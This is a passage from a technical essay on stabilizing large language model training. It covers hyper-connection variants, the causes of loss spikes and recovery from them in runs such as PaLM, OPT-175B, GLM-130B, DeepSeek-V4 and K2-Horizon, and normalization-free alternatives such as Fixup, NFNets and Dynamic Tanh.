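Liu and colleagues found that trained models avoid this by hardly mixing their streams at all. In their mHC model, the median largest entry in each row stayed between 0.90 and 1.0 at every depth and was almost always on the diagonal, so each stream mostly carried forward its own content. They suggest that the constrained designs may be stable because they mix so little.

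Their alternative keeps the row and column sums at 1 and the norm at 1, but allows negative entries. With three streams, for example, it permits

$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns streams of 6, 0 and 0 into 4, −2 and 4. The average is still 2 and the length is still 6, but the streams have genuinely mixed. In three models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, this version raised average benchmark accuracy over mHC by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points. Those are small differences in small models. *oHC* (2026) uses rotation matrices for a similar reason, since a rotation neither amplifies nor shrinks the streams.

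In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, tested the parts of the design separately. They trained larger models, with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Fixed gates read the plain average of the streams and write equally to all of them.

| Gates | Mixing | Loss | Average benchmark score |
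|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary residual connection | none | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| learned | unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| learned | doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| learned | none | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| fixed | unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| fixed | doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |

Learned gates without mixing did about as well as mHC, and so did unconstrained mixing with fixed gates. Either part alone gives most of the benefit, which helps explain DeepSeek's early result. DeepSeek added mixing first, so most of the gain appeared at that step, and adding the gates afterward gave little further improvement.

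The result in the last row follows from the mathematics, so it isn't strong evidence against the constraint. Fixed gates use only the average of the streams, and doubly stochastic mixing never changes that average, so the network amounts to an ordinary residual network. The comparison between mHC and learned gates without mixing is more informative. Its result held in models with 30 billion parameters, where both had a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for ordinary connections. This also confirms, outside DeepSeek, that several streams give a modest improvement.

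As a deliberate stress test, Zhang and colleagues then trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate. The gradients of the mHC model spiked to about 1.9 million, while those of the version without mixing stayed bounded. V4-Pro shows that mHC can work at ordinary learning rates, but mixing brought no clear gain in quality.

SimpleHC drops mixing and computes the gates for four sublayers at once, so the GPU reads the wide stream less often. At the largest width tested, it added 2.4% to training time, compared with 7.0% for mHC. Tencent had already left out mixing in a preview of its Hy4 model.

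### Stability work in the service of performance

QK-norm and the reordering of LayerNorm solved problems that developers met when they tried to enlarge an existing design. With multi-stream residual connections, the instability came from a change made to improve performance. ByteDance's design gave up some of the stability of ordinary residual connections to reach a lower loss at the same model size. mHC made the design viable by restoring much of that stability while keeping the lower loss.

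No larger model is known to have failed for lack of mHC. The 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections was unstable but finished training and beat its ordinary counterpart. "DeepSeek-V4" reports that unconstrained mixing often becomes unstable when many layers are stacked, so a model as deep as V4-Pro probably needed some constraint to mix streams. But it didn't have to mix them, since Kimi K2 had already passed a trillion parameters with a design that largely followed DeepSeek-V3, which has ordinary residual connections.

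V4-Pro's short delay is therefore stronger evidence that DeepSeek adopted mHC quickly than that mHC made a larger model possible. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.2, but DeepSeek could probably have built a model of that size without mHC, with a slightly higher loss. DeepSeek's researchers do describe the width of the residual stream as a new way to scale models, alongside computation and data. In that sense, mHC increased scale directly by making a stream four times as wide safe enough to use.

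Learned gates with no mixing are the best substitute for the technique, and they are simpler. They give nearly all of its benefit and keep the clear path intact, but the evidence for this at larger model sizes became available only after DeepSeek had trained V4.

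## Loss spikes in large training runs

Pre-norm, QK-norm and constrained residual streams make a failed run less likely, but large runs still have loss spikes. DeepSeek-V4 had them despite using mHC, and so did the K2-Horizon models. Engineers have become good at getting a run past a spike, often without knowing what caused it.

### What engineers do about a spike

Training software records the loss and the length of the gradient at every step. Every few hundred steps it also saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. Long runs need checkpoints because hardware breaks. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the failures. Engineers can resume from a checkpoint after a GPU breaks, and they can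 undo a loss spike the same way.

Gradient clipping is the first defense against loss spikes because it acts automatically at every step. With a threshold of 1, it scales a gradient of length 20 down to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. But several clipped steps in the same bad direction can still harm training.

If the loss jumps anyway, engineers first have to decide whether to act. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system for changing the batch size during training, distinguishes narrow spikes that recover on their own from wide ones that need intervention. Engineers usually respond to a wide spike with a rollback, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the spike began. They may also skip the batches around the spike or lower the learning rate or clipping threshold. A rollback requires repeating computation, and a lower learning rate can slow all later learning.

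### Three runs in 2022

Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS*, its engineers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the roughly 200 to 500 batches of data that had triggered the spike, and the spikes did not return. In total, the rollbacks repeated only about 2,000 steps.

To test whether bad data caused the spikes, PaLM's engineers took the batches from around a spike and trained on them from a different checkpoint. The loss didn't spike, so the data alone was not enough; the weights also had to be in a particular state. Skipping the batches worked because the model was not trained on them while its weights were in that state.

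Meta had a harder time training OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3's size and performance (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The planned peak rate of 0.00012, which was 50% higher than the rate for Meta's 66-billion-parameter model, may have contributed to the problem.

The engineers used two warning signs to choose restart points. In 16-bit arithmetic, very small gradients round to zero, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before backpropagation and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. It lowers the factor whenever a gradient overflows. Around the time of a divergence, this factor fell towards zero and the last layer's activations grew sharply, so the engineers restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations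 shrank afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues tried several other remedies during the run. Lowering the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 helped early on. Resetting the loss factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent stalled progress, so they switched back. They had also left out parts of their planned training text after tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model showed that these parts made gradient spikes more likely. The data evidently contributed to spikes, although PaLM's test showed that the data alone was not enough to cause them.

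Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts of the OPT-175B training run in two months, and probably more than 70 automatic ones. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on Meta's published logbook, estimates that the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. The lost time can't be attributed mainly to unstable training, because so many of the recorded interruptions were hardware failures.

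The third record is *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a model trained by Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. The team had 768 GPUs for 60 days. More than 30 preliminary trials at around 100 billion parameters failed. Pre-norm, ordinary post-norm and normalization both before and after each sublayer all left the model unstable. DeepNorm, the version of post-norm with a stronger shortcut, worked best. In the team's 70-layer model, it multiplied the shortcut by $\sqrt{140}$, or about 11.8.

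Spikes still occurred, and Zeng and colleagues noticed that a collapse usually followed a jump in the gradient by a few steps. The jump usually came from the embedding layer, which stores the vector for each token. Early in training, its gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than that of other layers. They shrank it by replacing each embedding $e$ with

$$\alpha e + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{stop}(e)$$

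where $\mathrm{stop}(e)$ has the same value as $e$ but passes no gradient back. The two parts add up to $e$, so the model's output stays the same, while the embedding receives only a fraction $\alpha$ of its gradient. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 removed most of the spikes in their tests.

It isn't obvious why this works, since Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Part of the benefit may have come through clipping. If the embedding gradient is a hundred times longer than the rest of the gradient, clipping the full gradient to length 1 leaves almost nothing for the other layers, and their share changes whenever the embedding gradient fluctuates.

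The final run processed 400 billion tokens and diverged only three times, late in training. The developers recovered it by shrinking the embedding gradient further. Using bfloat16 could also have reduced their problems, because attention logits were outgrowing the range of the 16-bit format they used, and bfloat16 has a much wider range. But bfloat16 needed about 15% more GPU memory and did not work on older GPUs, and the developers wanted many people to be able to use the model.

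### Steps too large for the slope

Most theories of spikes start from a limit on the step size. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $k$, the loss is about $kw^2/2$, where $w$ is the distance from the bottom. A gradient step changes $w$ to

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta k)\,w_t$$

The distance shrinks only if $\eta k$ is below 2. Above that, each step overshoots to the other side and lands further away.

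Farid uses a model with two weights and the loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2/2$ to show how a spike can then end by itself. The loss is zero along the valley $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and the curvature across the valley is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is smallest, at 2, where both weights equal 1. With a learning rate of 0.95, training is stable only where the curvature is below $2/0.95$, or about 2.11. A run that starts where the curvature is higher oscillates across the valley, and its loss rises tenfold within two steps. The oscillation also moves the weights along the valley, and they settle where the curvature is 2.01.

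A run can cross this limit because the effective step grows or because the valley becomes steeper. Researchers have proposed mechanisms of both kinds.

### Adam's slow average

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Adam moves each weight by $-\eta\, m_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)$. Because $v$ usually changes more slowly than $m$, Adam can respond to a sudden large gradient while still dividing by a value that mostly reflects earlier, smaller gradients.

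In 2023, Molybog and others proposed that this happens in large language models, citing training runs of models with up to 546 billion parameters. As Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) summarize the proposal in *Weight-norm Criticality*, the gradients in early layers can shrink almost to zero, along with Adam's record of them, and then a large gradient arrives.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.001 for a long time and then jumps to 0.1 for ten steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a common default, the update grows to 6.5 times its earlier size. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it stays almost the same because $v$ adjusts faster to the larger gradients. This agrees with other researchers' finding that lowering $\beta_2$ can reduce spikes.

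OPT-175B, GLM-130B and K2-Horizon all had spikes with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, so the lag probably isn't the whole explanation. But the example understates the danger in one way, because real gradients often change sign, which makes $m$ small compared with $\sqrt{v}$. If the gradients suddenly keep the same sign, updates can grow several-fold even with the lower $\beta_2$.

### Large gradients at the start

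"Spike No More", by Takase and others, examines the size of the gradients. Farid cites its finding that correctly scaling the embeddings and residual connections can prevent spikes.

Embeddings probably matter for loss spikes because LayerNorm divides the gradient by the standard deviation of its input. If the entries of a newly initialized token vector have a standard deviation of 0.01, the first LayerNorm makes the gradient reaching that vector about 100 times larger. This explanation fits GLM-130B's huge early embedding gradients well, but it fits the model's three late divergences less well because training had changed the embeddings by then.

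### Weight decay and normalization

Li and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describe a way for the valley to become steeper. When a normalization layer follows a set of weights $u$, only their direction affects the loss, so halving their length quadruples the curvature. Weight decay keeps shrinking them and can push them towards the limit. Training stays stable only while

$$\|u\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}}$$

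where $\rho$ is the curvature multiplied by the squared length of the weights, a product that rescaling leaves unchanged. If the weights have length 10 and the curvature is 4, $\rho$ is 400. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is a length of 2, where the curvature has risen to 100.

To test this, they trained small networks on handwritten digits. Stronger weight decay produced larger spikes in networks with batch normalization or LayerNorm, but not in networks without normalization. In networks with batch normalization, the large spikes occurred when a layer's weights stayed below a related limit, calculated from the curvature along the gradient. Spikes also became more frequent in a 187-million-parameter transformer as weight decay rose from 0 to 0.5 and then 1.

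The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they don't show that it causes spikes at weight decay settings of 0.1 or less, which OPT-175B, GLM-130B, DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon all used.

### Low precision in the output layer

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* studies "time-bomb spikes", slow divergences that begin only after most of the training budget has been used. Two models with 404 million parameters had almost the same loss for most of 96 billion training tokens, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise steadily.

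The problem starts when the output logits drift in the same direction. For each training example, the gradients of the output layer add up to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent never changes the average output vector. Adam's updates don't add up to zero, because Adam divides each gradient by a different amount. For example, gradients of −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to zero, but if Adam divides them by typical sizes of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, they become −1, 2 and 2, which add up to 3.

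In theory, this drift is harmful only when rounding blurs the differences between logits. To test this, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model at three levels of precision. The version that kept the whole output layer in bfloat16 diverged first. The version that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic diverged later, and the 32-bit version remained stable. The logits grew in all three, so growth alone did not cause the divergence. Rounding error in the output layer rose by orders of magnitude before each divergence.

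Replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum for just the output layer prevented these failures, and z-loss greatly reduced them. Weight decay delayed them, but Li and colleagues found that too much weight decay causes a different kind of spike.

The same researchers also studied fast spikes, after which the loss recovers. Skipping the batches that triggered them and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but slowed learning. Adding learned gains to the normalization layers worked much better in all five pairs of runs that differed only in that change.

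These models were small, and the researchers provoked failures with high learning rates. The precision test used a peak learning rate of 0.1, about 700 times the rate for K2-Horizon's largest model. In November 2026, Farid still listed the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem. More than one of these mechanisms may well operate in the same run.

### Routing from older weights in DeepSeek-V4

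Rollbacks were only a temporary fix for DeepSeek's engineers, because the spikes came back. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that spikes always occurred together with unusually large activations in the mixture-of-experts layers, where a small router network chooses which experts process each token. The routing seemed to make the large activations worse, so the engineers tried to break the feedback loop between routing and activations.

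Their method, Anticipatory Routing, chooses experts with slightly outdated weights:

1. Some steps before step $t$, the software fetches the data for step $t$ and runs it through the model as it is at that moment.
2. It stores the router's choice of experts for every token.
3. At step $t$, the up-to-date model processes the data but sends each token to the experts chosen earlier.

A sudden change in the weights then cannot change the routing at the same step. The extra pass adds about 20% to training time, so the engineers did not leave it on throughout. When the software detects a spike, it rolls training back a short way, switches on Anticipatory Routing for a while and then returns to normal training. Used this way, the method added a negligible amount to total training time.

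They also clamped activations in the feedforward layers, which multiply one set of numbers by another that acts as a gate. Throughout training, they kept the first set between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no product could exceed 100.

DeepSeek's engineers say that the two techniques kept training stable without making the models worse, but they give no spike counts and no comparison with a run without them. They also say that there is not yet a full theoretical explanation of why the techniques work.

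Fujitake (2026), in *EnergyCal*, reached a similar position with a much smaller mixture-of-experts model of 4 billion parameters. Training produced spikes with both Muon and a variant of it. An expert that receives no tokens at a given step can still have momentum from earlier steps, so Fujitake looked at the size of each expert's update. His rule measures the strength of the update direction and weakens the update when that strength is below a reference value of 0.8. At a strength of 0.4, for example, the main version of the rule halves the update.

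With the Muon variant, the average number of spikes per run fell from 37 to 3, though the two versions also used different learning rates. With plain Muon and otherwise identical settings, the total excess loss during spikes fell by about 96%. Every run finished, including the untreated ones. Fujitake doesn't claim to know the cause. He tried to prevent two individual spikes by changing a single update, and failed both times. He did not test whether making all the expert updates smaller would work as well.

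### K2-Horizon's spike counts

The *K2-Horizon* team published much more detailed records. While the 375-billion-parameter model was training, a monitor checked recent losses every half hour. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and passed 1.2 at least once, the monitor restarted training from the last checkpoint before the spike. Engineers could also manually roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

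To count spikes afterwards, the team compared the loss $y_t$ at each step with its recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a window covering 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from $m_t$. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. If the median is 0.89 and the median distance is 0.008, a loss of 1.07 gives a $z$ of about 15. A spike begins when $z$ rises above 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps.

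The team counted spikes both in the training history of the finished model and on branches they discarded by going back to a checkpoint. A restart counts as a rollback in the table only if it went back more than 250 steps.

| Run | Steps | Spikes in final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Longest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
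| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B, mixture of experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The largest model needed the most rollbacks per step, but larger models were not always less stable. The 7B and 32B models saw the same batches in the same order, and the 7B model had four times as many spikes in its final history. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and the 3.7B model had far more spikes. The training data can't explain these differences, which supports the conclusion PaLM's engineers drew from their test.

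The longest rollback for the 7B model discarded about 440 billion tokens of training, which was more than GLM-130B's entire run but only 2% of the 7B model's schedule.

In the largest model, half of the first-phase spikes in the final training history lasted four steps or fewer. Others were much worse, including one around step 84,100 in which the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers resumed training from about 2,500 steps earlier, and the loss behaved normally when training reached the same steps again.

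Near step 199,555, the loss jumped to about 18. The monitor restarted the run from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. The spike stopped recurring only after a rollback to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared slightly later in training, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before another, deeper rollback allowed it to continue. The engineers had deliberately set no limit on retries because they treat repeated failure at one step as a sign that a checkpoint needs attention.

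The gradient was of almost no use for predicting spikes early enough to act. Each standard deviation increase in gradient size over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but earlier gradients had no measurable predictive value. A monitor that runs every half hour can't respond in that time. Gradient clipping, which affected 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, evidently did not prevent spikes.

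The team suspects that its learning rate schedule caused the late spikes. It kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining for every model except the smallest, whose rate it lowered gradually. The smallest model had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% for the others. When the team later trained the 375B model for another 57,000 steps, mostly at a lower rate, there were only 12 spikes and three rollbacks.

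K2-Horizon's engineers also changed the normalization in four of the models. RMSNorm can produce a single output as large as $\sqrt{d}$ for a vector of $d$ numbers, which is about 72 in the 32B model. Splitting the vector into four groups and normalizing each separately halves that limit. The engineers report that this greatly improved stability, but the evidence in the table is mixed. The least stable model, the 375B, didn't use groups, but the second least stable, the 7B, used four.

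### Loss curves that match across sizes

*K2-Horizon* also used its runs to test a pattern that Bergsma and others reported in 2026. If you divide each model's loss by its final value and plot it against the fraction of training completed, models of different sizes should follow the same curve, provided their settings scale together.

The team made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters. It set weight decay by a related rule, so that earlier weight values lose influence over a fixed fraction of the run. With these settings, the loss curves of the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models nearly coincided when each was divided by its final loss. This normalization guarantees only that the curves meet at the end of training.

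If a small model's loss curve predicts how a large model's loss should fall, engineers could use it to check the large run early, because a steady departure from the curve suggests a bad setting. This comparison would be poor at detecting spikes, however. The 7B model's curve matched the others even though its run needed 43 rollbacks, because the plot omits the steps that were rolled back and shows only every hundredth step of the rest.

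### Larger runs or cheaper ones

The clearest evidence that large runs failed without these measures is GLM-130B's 30 or more abandoned trials. Its developers changed several things between trials, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. When engineers roll back a run, the discarded branch shows what the same model did without the intervention. But it shows this only up to the point where they stopped it, and many narrow spikes would have recovered on their own.

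Rescuing a run contributes to a larger model immediately, because the rescued run is the one training that model. PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. But GLM-130B and OPT-175B were no larger than GPT-3, and GLM-130B's developers chose its size so that it would fit on a single server with eight GPUs. Among these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the strongest evidence that new measures were needed at a larger size, because rollbacks were no longer enough.

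How much spike handling matters depends on the developer's budget. GLM-130B's team had a borrowed cluster for 60 days and could not have started again after a late divergence, so finishing the model depended on handling spikes. A richer company could restart with a lower learning rate, so for it spike handling mainly saves money. When recovering from a spike takes little compute, developers can also choose riskier settings. K2-Horizon's engineers kept the learning rate at its peak and accepted the spikes that this probably caused, which used up some of the stability margin without adding parameters.

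Lowering the learning rate is the oldest alternative to rollbacks, and OPT-175B's engineers used both. Higher precision in the output layer, z-loss and better-scaled embeddings each remove a possible cause of spikes in advance, but nobody has shown that any combination of them prevents every spike in a very large model. Developers have still trained such models. PaLM's engineers skipped data to avoid spikes, although they had shown that the data alone did not cause them, and DeepSeek trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with two remedies that it could not fully explain.

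## How much scale the techniques bought, and whether it brought more risk

Nearly all large models contain normalization layers, but this doesn't prove that the models need them. Researchers have spent years training deep networks without normalization, and their results help show how much of the growth in model size depended on any one technique.

### Deep networks without normalization

*Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) analyzes how far the first training steps move a network's output. A training step pushes all the residual branches' contributions in similar directions, so with $L$ branches the output moves about $L$ times as far as a single branch would move it. The total change doesn't depend on depth if each branch moves the output by only about $\eta/L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

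Suppose a branch is a chain of $m$ multiplications, $F(x) = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_m x$. The gradient for the last weight, $a_m$, contains the product of all the others. Changing $a_m$ then changes $F$ in proportion to the same product, so the product counts twice:

$$\Delta F \propto \eta\,(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_{m-1}\, x)^2$$

If $x$ is 1 and the first $m-1$ weights are equal, this comes to $\eta/L$ when each of those weights is $L^{-1/(2m-2)}$. Fixup multiplies the usual starting weights inside each branch by this factor and starts the branch's last layer at zero. For 100 branches of two layers each, the factor is 0.1. Fixup also adds a few learned numbers, including one multiplier per branch.

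A 10,000-layer residual network with Fixup did as well as a batch-normalized one after a single pass through CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues had the resources for only one pass at that depth, so the result shows only that such a network starts learning properly. In full training on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had an error of 27.6% with Fixup and 23.6% with batch normalization. The Fixup network had the lower training error, so the problem was overfitting. Training on blends of pairs of images, a method called mixup, reduced its error to 24.0%, compared with 23.3% for batch normalization with mixup. Fixup also replaced LayerNorm in two translation transformers without making the translations worse.

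SkipInit had already come close to batch normalization on CIFAR-10. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, then closed the remaining gap on ImageNet. Their networks, called NFNets, calculate how large the residual stream should be instead of measuring it:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha f_i(h_i/\beta_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the predicted standard deviation of $h_i$ at initialization. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, each block adds 0.04 to the variance, so a stream that starts with a variance of 1 reaches 2 after 25 blocks. NFNets also rescale their weights to stop average activations from drifting, and clip a unit's gradient when it is large compared with the unit's weights. If the threshold is 0.01 and a unit's weights have length 5, clipping limits its gradient to a length of 0.05. Clipping made it workable to train with large batches,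 which earlier networks without normalization had handled poorly.

The largest NFNet reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record for models trained without extra data. A smaller one matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading batch-normalized network, and trained 8.7 times faster. Most of that speed came from a design better suited to the hardware, since NFNets with batch normalization were only 20% to 40% slower than those without. But two of the larger versions were unstable with batch normalization. Brock and colleagues attributed this to the 16-bit arithmetic they needed to fit these networks in memory.

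### Replacing LayerNorm with a curve

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found a very simple replacement for LayerNorm. Their team included Kaiming He, who had led the development of ResNet. When they plotted the outputs of LayerNorm in trained transformers against its inputs, many of the deeper layers produced an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values fell on its nearly straight middle section, and LayerNorm squashed the few extreme ones. Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh, applies such a curve directly:

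$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Training adjusts $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the layer computes no averages or variances. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the layer turns inputs of 1, 4 and 50 into 0.46, 0.96 and 1.00 before applying the gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.

Zhu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's LLaMA language model with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The final loss with Dynamic Tanh was never more than 0.01 above the loss with RMSNorm. Vision transformers that kept the multiplier $\alpha$ but dropped the squashing diverged after reaching about 60% accuracy, so the squashing is essential. Dynamic Tanh still normalizes to some extent, since $\alpha$ ended up close to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs.

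The older substitutes did badly in vision transformers, even with the learning rate tuned for each method. The figures are ImageNet accuracies.

| Model | LayerNorm | Fixup | SkipInit | Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 82.3% | 77.2% | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L | 83.1% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |

Dynamic Tanh worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets, and in language models the starting value of $\alpha$ needs careful tuning. The best value for attention layers fell from 0.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.2 in the 70-billion one. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynamic Tanh as fragile at depth, although the 70-billion-parameter model trained successfully with 80 blocks. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that a related function does better than LayerNorm and RMSNorm on images, speech and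 DNA.

Researchers can also remove normalization gradually while training small language models, as *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes for models trained on a collection of simple stories. Removing the final normalization layer as well worked best with an extra loss term that holds the output at a fixed scale, which does part of what that layer did.

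### Some fix, or this fix

Deep networks clearly needed some technique to stabilize training. De and Smith's 1,000-layer residual networks could be trained only if they had normalization or weaker residual branches, and vision transformers diverged when a simple learned multiplier replaced LayerNorm. The evidence that deep networks needed one particular technique is much weaker, because several techniques have a similar effect. Batch normalization, Fixup, SkipInit and NFNets all make each residual branch weak at the start of training, and highway networks did something similar in 2015 by starting with their gates mostly closed.

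But these substitutes did not exist when normalization was first adopted. Fixup appeared four years after batch normalization, and Dynamic Tanh nine years after LayerNorm. Researchers also found several of these methods by studying what normalization does, so without it the methods might have come even later. I think losing any one technique would have delayed larger models, perhaps by a year or two, and made them harder to tune.

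### How much compute normalization saves

Another way to measure a technique is by how much computation it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Ho and others estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that all improvements in algorithms between 2012 and 2023 added up to a gain of about 22,000.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

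| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Older to newer encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| Older to newer activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, both pre-norm | 1.09 |
| Changes to the learning rate schedule | below 1.05 |

Moving the normalization was the most valuable of these changes, but the gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from modern normalization, activation function, position encoding and learning rate schedule predicts that a transformer with all four would have a gain of 3.55 over one with the older versions, but the measured gain was 1.33. An older part that fits badly with the rest of a modern model can do more harm there than it did in its original design.

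Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to replacing Long Short-Term Memory networks with transformers and a factor of 3.7 to a better balance between parameters and training data. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts designs and the four smaller changes. The team extrapolated these figures from models with at most 29 million parameters. When they changed the difference between the two architectures' scaling rates by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

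Every transformer in the study had residual connections, some form of normalization and GPT-2's rule for setting initial weights, so the experiments can't measure how much residual connections or careful initialization contributed. Their contribution may be part of the factor of 352, since they make it possible to stack transformer blocks.

The measure also captures stability poorly. It compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same loss, so it has no finite value if one of them never reaches that loss. The post-norm models in this study were small enough to train, but Nvidia's 752-million-parameter BERT was unstable until its developers moved LayerNorm. The gain of 1.87 at 3.6 million parameters therefore probably understates how much pre-norm helped at the sizes where it mattered most. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that RMSNorm and learning rate schedules make training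 more stable and reliable in ways their figures don't capture.

Even a generous estimate of the techniques' contribution is small compared with the growth in compute. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold between 2017 and 2023. Moore's law would have made hardware only about 32 times more efficient over a decade. Most of the growth therefore had to come from using specialized chips, using many more of them and training for longer, all of which cost money. Normalization and residual connections made it less of a gamble to use that much compute on a single model.

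### Wider models with more experts

Networks have become only modestly deeper since 2015. The deepest ResNet in that year's ImageNet competition had 152 layers, each a single convolution. The largest model in *K2-Horizon*, which appeared eleven years later and has 379 billion parameters, has 61 layers, but each is a transformer block that applies at least four sets of weights in sequence, two for attention and two in the feedforward network. Counting each set of weights as a layer gives about 244.

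Comparing transformers with each other avoids the problem.

| Model | Blocks | Width | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion |
| LLaMA 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 70 billion |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 35 billion |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 61 | 6,144 | 379 billion |

The K2-Horizon flagship has about 250 times as many parameters as GPT-2. An ordinary transformer's parameter count is proportional to its depth and to the square of its width. The extra depth accounts for a factor of about 1.3 and the extra width for a factor of 15, which leaves a factor of about 14 for the experts. There are 192 experts in each of 58 blocks, and each expert has about 33 million parameters, so together they hold roughly 368 billion of the total. The training data grew too, from GPT-2's 8 million web documents to about 17 trillion tokens.

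Part of the reason may be that language models make poor use of extra depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Layers in the second half of a model changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half, and skipping them did less damage to later computation. The researchers found no evidence that models use additional layers to combine more intermediate results in problems with many steps. When they matched the layers of a shallow model with those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers.

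In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and others argue that pre-norm leaves late blocks with little influence on the residual stream. To correct this, they divide the output of each LayerNorm by the square root of its layer's depth. *SpanNorm* (2026) proposes a different arrangement of normalization and tests it on models with up to 128 layers. In models with 740 million to 5 billion parameters, it raised average benchmark scores by 1.0 to 2.5 points over pre-norm. Developers may build deeper language models if methods like these also work at larger sizes.

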